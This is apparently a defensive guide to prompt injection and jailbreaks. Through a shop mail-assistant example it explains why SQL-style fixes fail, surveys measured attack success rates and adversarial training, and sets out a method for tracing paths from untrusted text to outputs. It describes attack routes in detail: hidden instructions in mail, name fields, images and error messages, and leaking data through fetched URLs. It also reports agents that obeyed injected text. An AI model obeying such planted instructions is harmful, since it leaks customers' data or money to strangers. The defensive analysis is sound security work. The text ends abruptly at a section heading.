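# Untrusted input, jailbreakable models and the paths between them: how to find, cut and test them

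## How text from strangers comes to steer a model's output

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model. The attacker places instructions in text that the model will read, and the model follows them instead of the instructions of the system's owner or user. The attacker doesn't need a stolen password or a bug in the code, only an e-mail or web page that the model reads. The weakness lies in the way these models take in text. Most explanations start from the attack's resemblance to SQL injection, an older attack on databases. Programmers have a reliable fix for SQL injection, but it doesn't work for prompt injection, and the reasons why determine how anyone can build such a system safely.

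### One sequence of tokens

A language model works on tokens, pieces of text about as long as a short word. It computes which token is likely to come next from the sequence so far, appends one, and repeats. Text can influence the answer only if it is in that sequence. In a typical product, the sequence holds the owner's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request, and whatever the software has fetched, such as a web page or a database record. An ordinary program has separate interfaces for its different inputs. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* that systems built on language models keep all their inputs in a single context memory, with textual separators between them.

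Developers mark each stretch of system, user or tool text in a chat model's input with special markers called role tags. They train the model to give system text the most authority and to use tool text only as information. But the tags are tokens too, and they affect the model only because of this training. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) measured how strong that effect is. The researchers wrapped identical passages of web text in each role tag in turn and trained a simple classifier to identify the tag from the model's internal activations. Because the passages were the same under every tag, the classifier could learn only the effect of the tag. The researchers then ran it on a short conversation about gardening, where style affected the scores more than the tags did. Passages in the style of a model's private reasoning scored 85% as "reasoning" under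 the correct tags, 83% with all tags removed, and 85% when the researchers wrapped the whole conversation in user tags.

That detailed case concerns one small model, gpt-oss-20b, though text in a user's style inside tool tags gave similar results in other models. The measure also predicts behaviour. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak a file, the success rate rose from 2% where the injected text caused the least role confusion to 70% where it caused the most. Schneier on Security's *Interesting Paper Exploring Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the authors' description of role tags as "a formatting trick that became the security architecture".

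### The shop assistant

An agent is a language model that chooses and makes tool calls, such as sending mail or querying a database. An April 2023 post in Willison's series *Prompt injection* (2025) describes the usual pattern. The developer tells the model to write a line in an agreed form whenever a task needs, say, a mail search. Ordinary code scans the output for that form, runs the search, and puts the results into the next prompt, and the model generates again. Each round can bring in more text from outside. Code could easily filter the agreed form out of that text, but an attacker can write a request in plain language instead, and it will work if the model turns it into a call.

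An online shop might use such an agent to handle customer mail. The agent reads each message, looks up orders, opens links that customers send, writes replies, issues refunds, and produces a daily summary for the staff, who are its users. Some of what it reads comes from customers, who are strangers.

| Point in the system | Role | What happens there |
|---|---|---|
| Mail body | untrusted source | A stranger chooses every word, including words that a human reader would not see |
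| Attachment | untrusted source | A stranger supplies the text or picture inside the file |
| Linked page | untrusted source | Whoever runs the page can change it after sending the mail |
| Name field | untrusted source | Customers fill it in themselves, and the shop's database stores it |
| Reply | sink | Text leaves the shop for the sender's address |
| Refund | sink | Money leaves the shop |
| Fetched link | sink | A request goes to an outside server, along with anything the address contains |
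| Staff summary | sink | An employee reads it and acts on it |

Untrusted input is any text, image or file that someone other than the system's owner or its user could have written or altered, wherever it is stored. The content of the name field, for example, comes from the shop's own database and looks like the shop's own data, but a customer typed it. Wang and colleagues report that most studies treat documents from a retrieval database as trusted, though they themselves call them partially trusted. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, are stricter and treat everything as untrusted except the system prompt and the user's direct input. They concede that even direct input can be unsafe to trust, because a user may paste in something that a stranger wrote. The stricter definition is the right one for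 the shop.

A sink is a point where model output takes effect: a reader's screen, a link that the software fetches, a tool call, a stored memory. A path is a route by which untrusted input can influence what reaches a sink. The table's row for fetched links covers both output and input, since fetching a link sends an address out and brings a page back in.

### The cure for SQL injection, step by step

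Simon Willison, a software developer, proposed the name "prompt injection" in September 2022. *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022) discusses an experiment by Riley Goodside, who had asked the model GPT-3 to translate a sentence into French. The sentence contained an instruction to drop the task and print something else, which GPT-3 did, even when the prompt warned that the text might contain tricks. Willison was struck that people were building products on GPT-3 by appending the customer's text to a fixed instruction and sending the joined string to the model, a mistake web programmers had made before.

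Programs query most databases in a formal language called SQL. Suppose the shop's website builds its query for a customer's orders by joining three strings: the beginning of the query, the name the customer typed, and a closing quotation mark.

```
SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = 'Ana Ruiz'
```

The database receives one string and parses it as SQL, in which quotation marks separate a value from the commands around it. If someone enters a name containing a quotation mark, the parser treats that mark as the end of the value and the rest of the name as SQL. In Willison's example, the rest is a command to delete a table, and the database runs it even though it was entered as data.

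The cure is a parameterised query, with a placeholder where the name belongs.

```
SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = ?
```

The program passes the query and the name separately. The query's structure is fixed before the name is added, so the name can only be a value, whatever characters it contains, and nobody has to recognise a hostile one. Narisetty and colleagues find that "detection lost and structure won" in other attacks of this family too, such as cross-site scripting, where a stranger's text runs as code in a web page.

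Willison hoped for an equivalent of parameterized SQL queries, in which a call to the model would carry the instructions in one field and the data in others. A version of GPT-3 already accepted an instruction and an input separately, but injections in the input still worked, so the model itself was not keeping the two separate. Four days after his first post, Willison wrote in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection* (2022) that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection. In April 2023 he added to the first post that "parameterized prompts" looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, on the current architecture of language models.

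Narisetty and colleagues explain that parameterised queries work because SQL has a grammar that lets a parser tell code from data. Natural language has no such grammar, and language models follow instructions wherever they appear. A request to list last week's orders reads the same whether the shop's manager gives it or a customer's letter quotes it. Stricter quotation does not help much, because no parser enforces quotation marks in a prompt as one does in SQL, and they are only tokens that make some continuations more likely than others. Goodside suggested wrapping the text for translation in JSON, a data format with fixed rules for quotation marks, but another developer, Brian Mastenbrook, found an input that appeared to get through.

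Sanitising input, an older defence, still works when the input has a fixed format. To sanitise data is to transform or restrict it so that it can no longer carry an attacker's instructions to a given sink. MITRE's *CWE-1427*, the entry for this weakness in a public catalogue of software flaws, describes a program that prompts a model to explain the difference between two catalogue entries and copies the user's two identifiers into the prompt. The fix is to check that each identifier consists of the letters CWE, a hyphen and digits, and to return an error for anything else. A similar check would work for an order number but not for a complaint about a broken kettle, because the assistant has to read free prose to do its job. MITRE rates the sanitisation of user input as highly effective without limiting the kind of input, but its example supports that rating only for input with a fixed format.

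### The NCSC's confusable deputy

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025, goes further and calls the comparison dangerous. David C, a technical director at the NCSC, wrote it after noticing that colleagues with years of experience in web security treated the two attacks as the same. A database handles instructions differently from data, so a mitigation can enforce the difference. A language model, he writes, only ever has the "next token". Engineers try to detect attacks, train models to prioritise instructions over data, or mark data for the model, but all these methods try to add a distinction that the technology does not have. He thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fully mitigate prompt injection in the way that parameterised queries mitigate SQL injection.

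David C instead proposes the "confused deputy", an established term for a program that someone with fewer rights tricks into misusing its rights. Willison had used the term for mail assistants in 2023. David C adds that engineers can fix a classical confused deputy, but a language model is "inherently confusable", so its owner can only make attacks less likely and less damaging, and must accept the remaining risk. He therefore advises owners to estimate the possible damage as if the attacker had direct access to every tool the model can call. The main protection should come from deterministic safeguards, meaning ordinary code that limits what the system can do whatever the model generates. While a model reads a stranger's text, it should have only the stranger's privileges, a rule he takes from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista. Where a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk,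 a language model may be the wrong tool.

David C also bases the "worse" in his title on history. SQL injection became known in the 1990s and peaked around 2010, when a great many websites used SQL, and better defaults came only after a decade of breaches. He sees generative AI entering most applications just as carelessly. He calls SQL injection rare today, but in March 2024 the FBI and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, were still urging manufacturers to stop shipping products with the flaw. If anything, this strengthens his case, since the flaw persists despite a known and easy fix.

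Narisetty and colleagues call prompt injection an old vulnerability class, but their account is closer to David C's than that suggests. Both blame the mixing of instructions with data, and both want enforcement outside the model. Narisetty and colleagues state flatly that no one can enforce the separation inside the model, while David C says only that a full mitigation may never come. His wording fits the evidence better, because nobody has shown that every possible architecture must fail, and Willison's doubts concerned the architecture of 2023. Both give the same advice to someone building a system with today's models.

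### Whose rules the attacker breaks

In most early demonstrations, the attacker typed into the product himself. In *Not what you've signed up for* (2023), Greshake, Endres and colleagues instead planted instructions in material that a model was likely to retrieve. They attacked Bing Chat, code-completion tools and test applications built on GPT-4. Invisible text on a web page could steer the chat in the browser's sidebar. Instructions could also arrive in an email to someone's assistant, or in a snippet that a user copied from a site and pasted. They argued that running a model over retrieved text is much like running arbitrary code. In this kind of attack, called indirect prompt injection, the instructions are in content that the model reads while working, whereas in direct injection they arrive in the user's own turn. Every attack on the shop assistant through a customer's email is indirect.

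A jailbreak is an input that makes a model do what its safety training or safeguards are meant to prevent, such as giving directions for making a weapon. It breaks the rules of the company that developed the model, whereas an injection breaks the rules of whoever owns or uses the system, which model developers may never have heard of. For example, the shop assistant is meant to issue refunds, but the shop does not want customers to decide who gets one. Willison (2024) objected to using "prompt injection" to mean jailbreaking. Under his definitions, which maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces, prompt injection requires a prompt that combines trusted and untrusted text. OWASP, whose lists of security risks many developers work from, instead classifies jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. Pillar Security's *The terminology problem causing security teams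 real risks* criticizes vendors for selling "prompt injection protection" without saying which attacks they mean, so buyers should ask.

Jailbreaks and prompt injections both reach the model as text in its token sequence. Ye and colleagues tried one kind of disguised text in both settings, in a chat alongside harmful requests and on a web page that an agent had to summarise. It drew forbidden answers in the chat and made the agent upload a secret file. Most of these models had resisted nearly all plainer attempts. Anyone whose text reaches a model can include any known jailbreak in it, even without an account on the system. If developers have trained the model to ignore instructions in customers' mail, a jailbreak can target that training as it would any other safeguard.

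Safety training therefore makes a model less likely to comply with hostile text, but current models still comply some of the time. When a model refuses, the text stays unaltered in the mail thread, and any model that later reads the thread will see it. The sender loses nothing from a refusal and can reword the message and send it again.

### One hostile complaint

A shop receives an email about a kettle with a cracked lid, with a genuine order number. Further down, the sender has written a passage for the shop's AI assistant, phrased like one of the shop's own procedures, to request the recent orders of other customers who bought the same kettle.

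The shop's code joins its standing instructions, the tool descriptions and the mail into one sequence. The model then generates an order lookup for the kettle. The lookup runs as a parameterised query, and the database returns the correct results because the request is well formed and comes from an authorised program. The code adds the results to the sequence. The model generates a reply that apologises for the lid and lists the orders, and the mail tool sends it to the address on the complaint. Every component has worked as its programmer intended, but the assistant has queried the database for a stranger who could not have done so himself. The path runs from the mail body to the reply. Theft became possible at the lookup, which combined private data with a stranger's instructions and an outgoing channel. Under the rule that David C recommends, the lookup would have returned only the sender's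 own orders.

The same passage can reach the model by other routes. It can be hidden in a photograph of the lid, as in an image injection that Greshake and colleagues built, or placed on a page that a harmless email links to. The least conspicuous route is the name field. A customer registers under a "name" that includes a sentence of instructions, and the website's parameterised query stores it exactly as typed, without harming the database. When the assistant looks up that customer's order weeks later, the sentence enters the token sequence with the rest of the record. The shop has protected the database from this text but not the model, which is why the definition of sanitising has to name a sink.

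The model can also leak the orders without putting them in a reply, by writing them into a web address. When the software opens the link, whoever runs the server receives them. A fraudulent refund involves no private data. The staff summary can do harm too, although it triggers no tool and looks the most harmless of the four sinks. Greshake and colleagues warn that people rely too readily on a model's confident account of a document. An employee who reads in the summary that a manager has already approved a refund may pay it by hand, and the assistant's log of tool calls won't record the payment.

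## Decide how far the model itself can be trusted

The simplest protection for the shop would be a model that never follows instructions in a customer's mail. No developer claims to have one, but the models of 2026 resist hostile text far better than earlier models. Whoever builds the assistant has to decide how much its safety can depend on that resistance. The evidence comes from testers who try to jailbreak models and from the injection tests that developers publish with each release.

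### What it takes to jailbreak a current model

The broadest evidence on jailbreaks is in the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which has studied more than 30 frontier systems since November 2023. The report covers models released up to October 2025. In every system they tested, AISI's testers found a universal jailbreak, meaning an attack that works across a range of malicious requests to a given model. The jailbroken models answered almost as accurately as similarly capable models with no safeguards.

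Models have become harder to jailbreak. AISI compared two models released six months apart, using requests for help with biological misuse. An expert jailbroke the first in 10 minutes with a publicly known attack. The second took more than seven hours and a new attack. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on his team's work at AISI, Xander Davies showed that this progress is uneven. One model took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but only about 10 minutes for other harmful subjects. The latest models from different companies took from about half an hour to five hours to jailbreak.

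AISI credits the gains to the effort that companies put into defences, such as separate classifiers that monitor the conversation. In data from a public attack competition, general capability explained only about a tenth of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097), so a shop can't expect the next model to be safe just because it is more capable. The defences also concentrate on a few subjects. For example, a classifier trained to spot questions about pathogens is unlikely to flag a letter that asks for a refund.

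FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) measures robustness in dollars instead of hours. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, broke known jailbreaks into building blocks and wrote a toolkit that recombines them automatically. In July 2026 it reported results from several hundred thousand prompts against four models under identical conditions. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, such as chemical weapons or cyber attacks. FAR.AI then calculated how much an attacker with the toolkit would have to spend to find one.

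Finding a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 cost $58 across all domains, and $24 for cyber attacks alone. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, it cost less than $300. Some of the successful attacks used parts that anyone could find in public forums and code repositories in about fifteen minutes. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. It estimates that, if one exists, an attacker would probably have to spend more than $14,000 to find it this way.

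The two studies' results are compatible because their attackers differed. AISI's experts had time and could invent new attacks, and they got into every system they tried. FAR.AI's toolkit recombines popular techniques, and FAR.AI deliberately held some attacks back. The $14,000 is a lower limit for one way of searching, and FAR.AI warns against treating it as proof of safety. For some models, expert attackers found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks as the automated search did.

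Testers have therefore found universal jailbreaks in Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and all the systems in AISI's study. There is good reason to infer that Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol have them too, but testers have not shown it. Davies has seen attackers respond to every improvement in defences with more sophisticated methods, and he thinks developers are a long way from a solution against dedicated adversaries. *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for the large model OpenAI released in September, claims only that OpenAI's production safeguards make jailbreaking "much more difficult".

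### How often injections succeed

Jailbreak testers ask a model for forbidden help, but the shop has more to fear from a letter that asks for something ordinary on behalf of the wrong person. The best public figures on this second risk come from system cards like OpenAI's, and those that come closest to being comparable use attacks that the security firm Gray Swan collected in public competitions. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) described one such competition, with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British and American government institutes.

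For the current benchmark, participants attacked frontier models in 28 new scenarios, trying to make agents leak private data, destroy data, compromise a system or move money. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 gives results for 1,130 of these attacks, selected because they worked against several models. A single attempt against Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time, and at least one of 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the rates were 3.1% and 20.0%. Anthropic tested its own models without added safeguards and its competitors' models through their public services, which may have included safeguards.

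| Model | Test | Added safeguards | Attempts | Attacks that succeeded | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan, 1,130 attacks | none | 1 | 0.2% | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan, 1,130 attacks | none | 15 | 2.0% | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan, 1,130 attacks | unknown | 15 | 20.0% | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan, 1,810 attacks | not stated | 15 | 27.0% | OpenAI |
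| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan, 1,810 attacks | on | 15 | 8.5% | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's internal test | not stated | 1 | 0.21% | OpenAI |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic's browser test | none | 10 per scenario | in 11 of 129 scenarios | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic's browser test | auto mode | 10 per scenario | in 0 of 129 scenarios | Anthropic |

OpenAI reports 99.79% defender success per query in its internal test, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The attacks come from GPT-Red, an automated attacker that OpenAI also uses in training, so the test mainly measures how well the model withstands an attacker it was trained against. The Gray Swan attacks succeeded more often. Their 8.5% success rate within 15 attempts means an average of at least 0.57% per attempt, even if no two successes overlapped, which is nearly three times the internal rate of 0.21%. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s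 GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* adds that OpenAI's percentages count successful attempts in its own test environments and do not give the probability of a breach in a real product.

Anthropic's card reports a Gray Swan result of 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, while OpenAI's card reports 27.0% for the same model. The most likely reason is that Anthropic used a set of attacks from the first quarter of 2026, while OpenAI used a larger set that also includes attacks from April. Opus 5's 2.0% and Astra's 8.5% therefore come from different tests, and a ranking based on them would partly reflect the difference between the attack sets.

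The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* notes that the zero in the last row of the table holds only with auto mode on. Auto mode adds two programs around the model, and an attack has to get past both. One inspects web pages and other tool results for injected instructions before the model acts on them, and the other blocks tool calls that look dangerous. Without them, attackers succeeded in 11 of the 129 scenarios and in 3.7% of all attempts. With extended reasoning also off, they succeeded in 15 scenarios. Anthropic ran this test in its own product, Claude Cowork. Developers who call the same model from their own code should plan with the higher figures unless they add comparable checks.

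Robustness in one setting is also a poor guide to robustness in another. Claude Mythos 5 did almost as well as Opus 5 on the Gray Swan attacks, with a 2.6% attack success rate within 15 attempts, yet without safeguards it failed in 71 of the 129 browser scenarios. Claude Sonnet 5 did worse on the Gray Swan attacks (5.9%) but failed in only 9 browser scenarios. No published figure covers the shop's own mailbox, tools and instructions, and these reversals suggest that a figure from a similar-looking benchmark may not apply to them.

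### Training a model against its attackers

OpenAI attributes much of Astra's improvement to adversarial training. Developers attack the model while it is still learning and train it on the attacks that work best, so the attacks get harder as it improves. This requires many effective attacks. According to OpenAI, GPT-Red found a successful attack on the older GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers.

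Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SecPO*, published a version of the method with its code and data, and explained why earlier training failed. They started from Meta-SecAlign, until then the best-defended open model. Its developers had taken ordinary tasks with accompanying text and added a stranger's instruction to the text. For each example, they had an undefended model write a good answer, which does the original task, and a bad answer, which obeys the added instruction. Training then made the good answer more probable relative to the bad one.

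This defence seemed to work against fixed attacks. On AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use tools, attacks succeeded 2.2% of the time with the defence and 26.9% without it. Chen and colleagues then let an attacking program revise its text up to 800 times per task. The program succeeded on 78.8% of tasks, compared with 81.3% against the undefended model. Testing against only one style of attack had made the defence look stronger than it was, and the developers of eleven other published defences made the same mistake.

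Chen and colleagues identified two faults. Meta-SecAlign had trained only on weak, fixed injections, and its training formula kept the model close to the undefended one in order to preserve its abilities. That formula, called direct preference optimisation (DPO), and its replacement, SecPO, differ in one term:

```
loss = −log σ(m)

m = β · log[ π(good | attacked) / π₀(good | r) ]
  − β · log[ π(bad  | attacked) / π₀(bad  | r) ]

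DPO:    r = the attacked input
SecPO:  r = the same input without the injection
```

Here π is the probability that the model in training assigns to an answer, and π₀ is the probability that the undefended model assigns to it. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant that sets how strongly the comparison counts. The loss is small when m is large, meaning that the model in training favors the good answer over the bad one by a wider margin than the undefended model does. Under DPO, the undefended model is also given the injection and often assigns the bad answer a higher probability. The model in training can then easily exceed the undefended model's margin, so the training updates shrink while it is still vulnerable.

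An ideal model would answer an attacked input exactly as the undefended model answers the clean one. Nobody has such a model, but the researchers inserted the injection themselves and still have the clean input, so they can compute the ideal model's probabilities for training by giving that input to the undefended model. The change keeps the direction of each correction but makes it larger for the examples in which the injection affected the undefended model most.

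To replace the weak injections, Chen and colleagues set up a search at every training step:

1. An attacking model proposes eight versions of an injection for each example.
2. The model in training answers all of them.
3. A judging model scores how far each answer followed the injection, and the program keeps the best attack.
4. The attacker sees the scores and tries again, for 30 rounds and 240 attempts in all.
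5. The model trains on the strongest attack found.

This took 18 hours on 16 H200 graphics processors for a small model, Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers then reused the stored attacks to train a larger one, Qwen3.6-27B, without searching again. On AgentDojo, the attacker with 800 attempts per task now succeeded on 8.8% of tasks, and the model's score on harmless tasks did not fall. These tests used different attack methods from the one used in training, so the model's resistance extended to methods it had not been trained on.

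The 8.8% comes from a subset of 80 tasks, so a persistent attacker still succeeded on seven of them. The method also assumes that the software marks the untrusted parts of the model's input, so the shop would have to mark the name field too. Chen and colleagues exclude both jailbreaks and tasks in which the model should follow some of the instructions in the untrusted text. The second exclusion matters more for a mail assistant, because its job includes acting on instructions in customers' letters, such as a request to send the replacement kettle to an office address. Training can teach a model to ignore everything in a letter that resembles a command, but the shop needs it to tell permitted requests from forbidden ones.

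### When the attacker tries again

A sender whose first mail fails can send another. If every attempt succeeds with the same probability p, and no attempt affects any other, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

```
1 − (1 − p)^n
```

(1 − p) is the chance that one attempt fails, and raising it to the power n gives the chance that all n fail. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports figures that test the formula. On an earlier Gray Swan benchmark, a single strong attack against Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time. The formula predicts 38% for ten attempts and 99% for a hundred, while Gray Swan measured 33.6% and 63.0%.

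The prediction is too high because some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. Whenever the chance of success varies between scenarios, putting the average into the formula gives too high a result. Suppose that Opus 4.5 was immune in 37% of the scenarios and that each attempt had a 7.5% chance of succeeding in the other 63%. The average success rate for one attempt is then 4.7%. At least one of ten attempts would succeed in 34% of all scenarios, and at least one of a hundred in 63%, very close to the measured values. Nobody measured this split, and other distributions would fit as well. Similar attempts would also widen the gap between the predicted and measured rates, since a model that has withstood one version of an attack is likely to withstand a near copy.

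Anthropic's computer-use test of Opus 5 shows the same effect directly. An automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios, and without safeguards 0.54% of them succeeded, about 15 out of 2,800. All the successes were in one scenario, where the rate was about 7.5%. If every scenario had been equally vulnerable, the formula would predict at least one success in nine of the 14.

The gap between formula and measurement shouldn't reassure an individual shop much, because it means that persistence is useless against some systems and highly effective against others. The owner doesn't know in advance which kind the shop has built, but an attacker can find out by writing to many shops.

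If 10,000 hostile mails arrive and each has a 0.2% chance of success, the figure for Opus 5, the shop should expect 20 successes. This holds even if the attempts are not independent, as long as 0.2% is the right average for this shop. If they are independent, the chance that all 10,000 fail is about two in a billion. A shop like the 13 resistant scenarios might see no successes, while one like the fourteenth could see 750. To keep the chance of even one success below 1%, the success rate for each independent attempt would have to be about one in a million, which is 1/2,000 of the Opus 5 figure.

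The figure of 20 may be too high. The Gray Swan attacks were a selection of the most effective ones, and most hostile mail will be cruder. Anthropic points out that real attackers usually don't know the system they are attacking, and that repeated attempts make them easier to catch. But the shop's assistant answers its mail, so the sender can learn from every reply, with almost no effort, how an attempt went. Someone who spreads the attempts over many addresses and weeks will not stand out among ordinary complaints.

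### Whether a low rate is enough

Some people close to the technology think models may soon be robust enough to rely on. Anthropic's Boris Cherny, quoted in Willison (2026), called Opus 5 "very hard to prompt inject successfully" and was more excited by this than by any of its other scores. The recent trend supports him. Between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, the share of successful attempts fell from 31.5% to 3.7% in the browser test and from 7.0% to 0.56% in a coding test, both without safeguards. On OpenAI's internal test, it fell from 3.77% to 0.21% between GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra. Three more tenfold reductions would bring 0.2% close to one in a million. A shop also doesn't need a perfect model, since it already accepts some losses from customers who lie about broken kettles.

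The opposing view is that even a low attack success rate guarantees nothing against someone who can retry. In December 2025, OpenAI compared prompt injection to scams and social engineering and called it unlikely ever to be fully solved (Fortune, 2025). David C of the NCSC had already reached much the same conclusion from the way the models work. The falling rates don't refute either of them, because testers measured those rates with the attacks of the day. Better attacks will follow, as they have after every earlier improvement in AISI's experience. New models also aren't always more robust than older ones. Without safeguards, Opus 5 did worse than the earlier Sonnet 5 in both the coding and the browser test, so a team that switches to a newer model may raise its risk.

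The sceptics have the better case wherever a single successful attack would be a disaster. If 20 out of 10,000 hostile emails each obtain a €30 refund, the shop loses €600, which the owner can budget for. But if one email can get the whole customer list sent to a stranger, the first success does nearly all the damage. The model's attack success rate is the same in both cases, so that rate alone can't show whether the system is safe enough.

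A working rule is therefore to design the system as if the attacker chooses the output whenever untrusted text is in the model's context, and to use measured rates only to judge the remaining risk. This is close to David C's advice to estimate the damage as if the attacker could call every tool directly, but it also covers text that only people read, such as the staff summary.

In the shop, the rule applies once the complaint about the kettle enters the model's context. From then on, the designer treats the reply, the refund, any link and the summary as if the customer had written them. The rule still applies after the model correctly ignores a suspicious passage, because the passage remains in the context. It stops applying in a new context without the complaint, unless a stored note or summary carries over the customer's words.

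This assumption is far too pessimistic as a forecast for a model that withstands 99.8% of strong attacks, and an owner who budgets for losses should use the measured rates. A designer should still make it when choosing which outputs the system will act on, because the attacker needs only one that does harm. It restricts the design little where the worst output would be a rude reply. It does rule out an assistant that reads strangers' mail and can refund any amount to any account, and no published attack success rate is low enough to make that design acceptable.

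Suppose instead that the shop's code limits each refund to the price of the sender's own order and pays it only to the original payment card. The worst output is now an undeserved refund. At the single-attempt rates in Anthropic's system card, 10,000 hostile emails would produce about 20 such refunds with Opus 5 and about 310 with GPT-5.6 Sol. The owner can weigh that difference against each model's price, and would keep the limit with either model.

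## Trace the paths and judge the harm at the end of each

A limit on refunds protects one of the shop's four sinks. To protect the others, the designer has to know every path a stranger's text can take to reach them and how much damage the worst output would do at each sink. Tracing the paths takes only a diagram of the system and some persistence. The hard part is finding them all, because an attacker may need only one path that the diagram lacks.

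### How to trace

1. List every place from which text, images or files can enter a model's context. Next to each, name everyone who could have written or altered what is there.
2. List every point where a model's output takes effect, and who or what receives it.
3. Go through each model's calls. If anything in the context is untrusted, mark everything the model generates from it as untrusted, and follow that output to wherever the software sends it.
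4. If marked output ends up somewhere that a model reads later, add that place to the sources. Repeat step 3 until a full pass adds no new marks.

Step 3 deliberately marks too much because it follows the working rule that the attacker chooses the model's output. The mark also covers the details that the model fills in when it calls a tool, so even data from a trusted database may need one. When the assistant looks up orders, the database returns true records, but a stranger may have chosen which ones, so the result needs a mark even if no stranger wrote any of it. Output that ordinary code produces without the model, such as a fixed acknowledgement of receipt, needs no mark. Software can keep more detailed marks while the system runs, under formal rules for labels, but one kind of mark is enough for a diagram.

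The usual mistake in step 1 is to consider where a text is now and forget who could have written it. The name field is one example, and so are notes that an agent saves for later conversations after reading a stranger's mail. Messages from another of the shop's agents are untrusted if that agent has read untrusted text. An employee who pastes a customer's letter into a chat with the assistant brings in the customer's words under the employee's name.

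A model learns what each tool does from a short description, which enters the context before any mail arrives and which the tool's publisher can usually change. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns that the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to tools, encourages users to combine tools from different sources. Attackers can also forge a user's click. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reports that the firm Manifold Security found this flaw in Anthropic's Claude for Chrome. The extension waited for a click before it ran any of nine built-in tasks but never checked whether the click was real, so any other extension in the browser could forge one and have Claude read the user's Gmail.

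Tool results, including error messages, need particular care. *CARI* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies software projects in which different teams run different parts. The attacker controls one part, such as a server, and puts instructions in its error messages. Another team's coding agent calls the server, receives the error and follows the instructions as if they were debugging advice. The agent did what the attacker wanted in 2,845 of 3,000 trials (94.8%) across ten attacks, five models and four programming languages. The attacks succeeded 61.3% of the time against the commercial agent Codex and 58.7% against Claude Code.

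The researchers then placed exactly the same text in different parts of the workflow.

| Where the agent met the text | GPT-5.4-mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| In a file about debugging | 8.9% | 2.2% |
| In a log from the running program | 35.6% | 57.8% |
| In an error returned after the agent's own action | 93.3% | 97.8% |

These models are smaller or older than the current leaders, so the comparison between rows is more useful than the rates themselves. A model that ignores hostile text in a document may follow it in an error message. The server's owner has the right to report what is wrong with the server, as Fu and colleagues point out, but not to decide what happens to files on someone else's computer. The agent can't simply ignore errors, because it needs them to do its work. If the shop's assistant opens a customer's link and gets an error page, the text of that error comes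 from whoever runs the site.

### Sixteen paths through one context

In the simplest design, the assistant handles the whole day's mail in a single context. Any text in that context can influence everything the model generates after it, so each of the four sources has a path to each of the four sinks. The table gives one possible result for each of the 16 paths.

| Source | Reply | Refund | Fetched link | Staff summary |
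|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mail body | The next customer's reply links to a false payment page | The sender gets money back for a kettle that works | The assistant opens an address that contains other customers' orders | The summary reports an approval that no manager gave |
| Attachment | Text in a photo adds other people's orders to the reply | A forged repair report leads the assistant to pay | Text in a photo sends the assistant to a page with more instructions | The summary leaves out a report of a burn |
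| Linked page | The reply promises a free replacement | A false tracking page shows that the kettle has come back | The assistant goes on to a second address, with order data in it | The summary recommends a false supplier |
| Name field | The reply reveals the shop's internal notes | Every lookup of the order triggers another refund | Every lookup sends the record to an outside server | The summary lists a stranger as a trusted wholesale buyer |

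The forged repair report and the false tracking page contain false facts, not instructions, and might mislead a human clerk in the same way. A model that ignored every instruction in customers' mail could still pay the refund, so a path matters even if the model resists injection perfectly.

A linked page can influence only what happens after the assistant fetches it, so it can't influence that fetch. It also couldn't influence the answer to a mail if the assistant always answered before opening the mail's links. But the model chooses the order in this design, and a sentence in the mail can lead it to open the link first. The designer should cross out a path because of the order of events only if ordinary code fixes that order.

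A fresh context for each letter would stop one customer from influencing the reply to another. But the staff summary draws on all the day's mail, so a single hostile letter could still change what the staff read about the other customers.

Step 4 usually turns up sources that nobody had listed. Suppose the model writes a reason for a refund and the refund tool saves it in the order record. Any later lookup brings that text back, so the order record becomes a fifth source and the shop has 20 paths. If the shop then connects a courier's tracking service, the requests sent to the courier add a sink and the results add a source, making six sources, five sinks and 30 paths. With everything in one context, the number of paths is always the number of sources times the number of sinks, so each new tool adds more paths than the one before. The total is a poor measure of the danger, though, since one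 path to an unlimited refund can be worse than ten paths to a rude reply.

### What an attacker gains at each kind of sink

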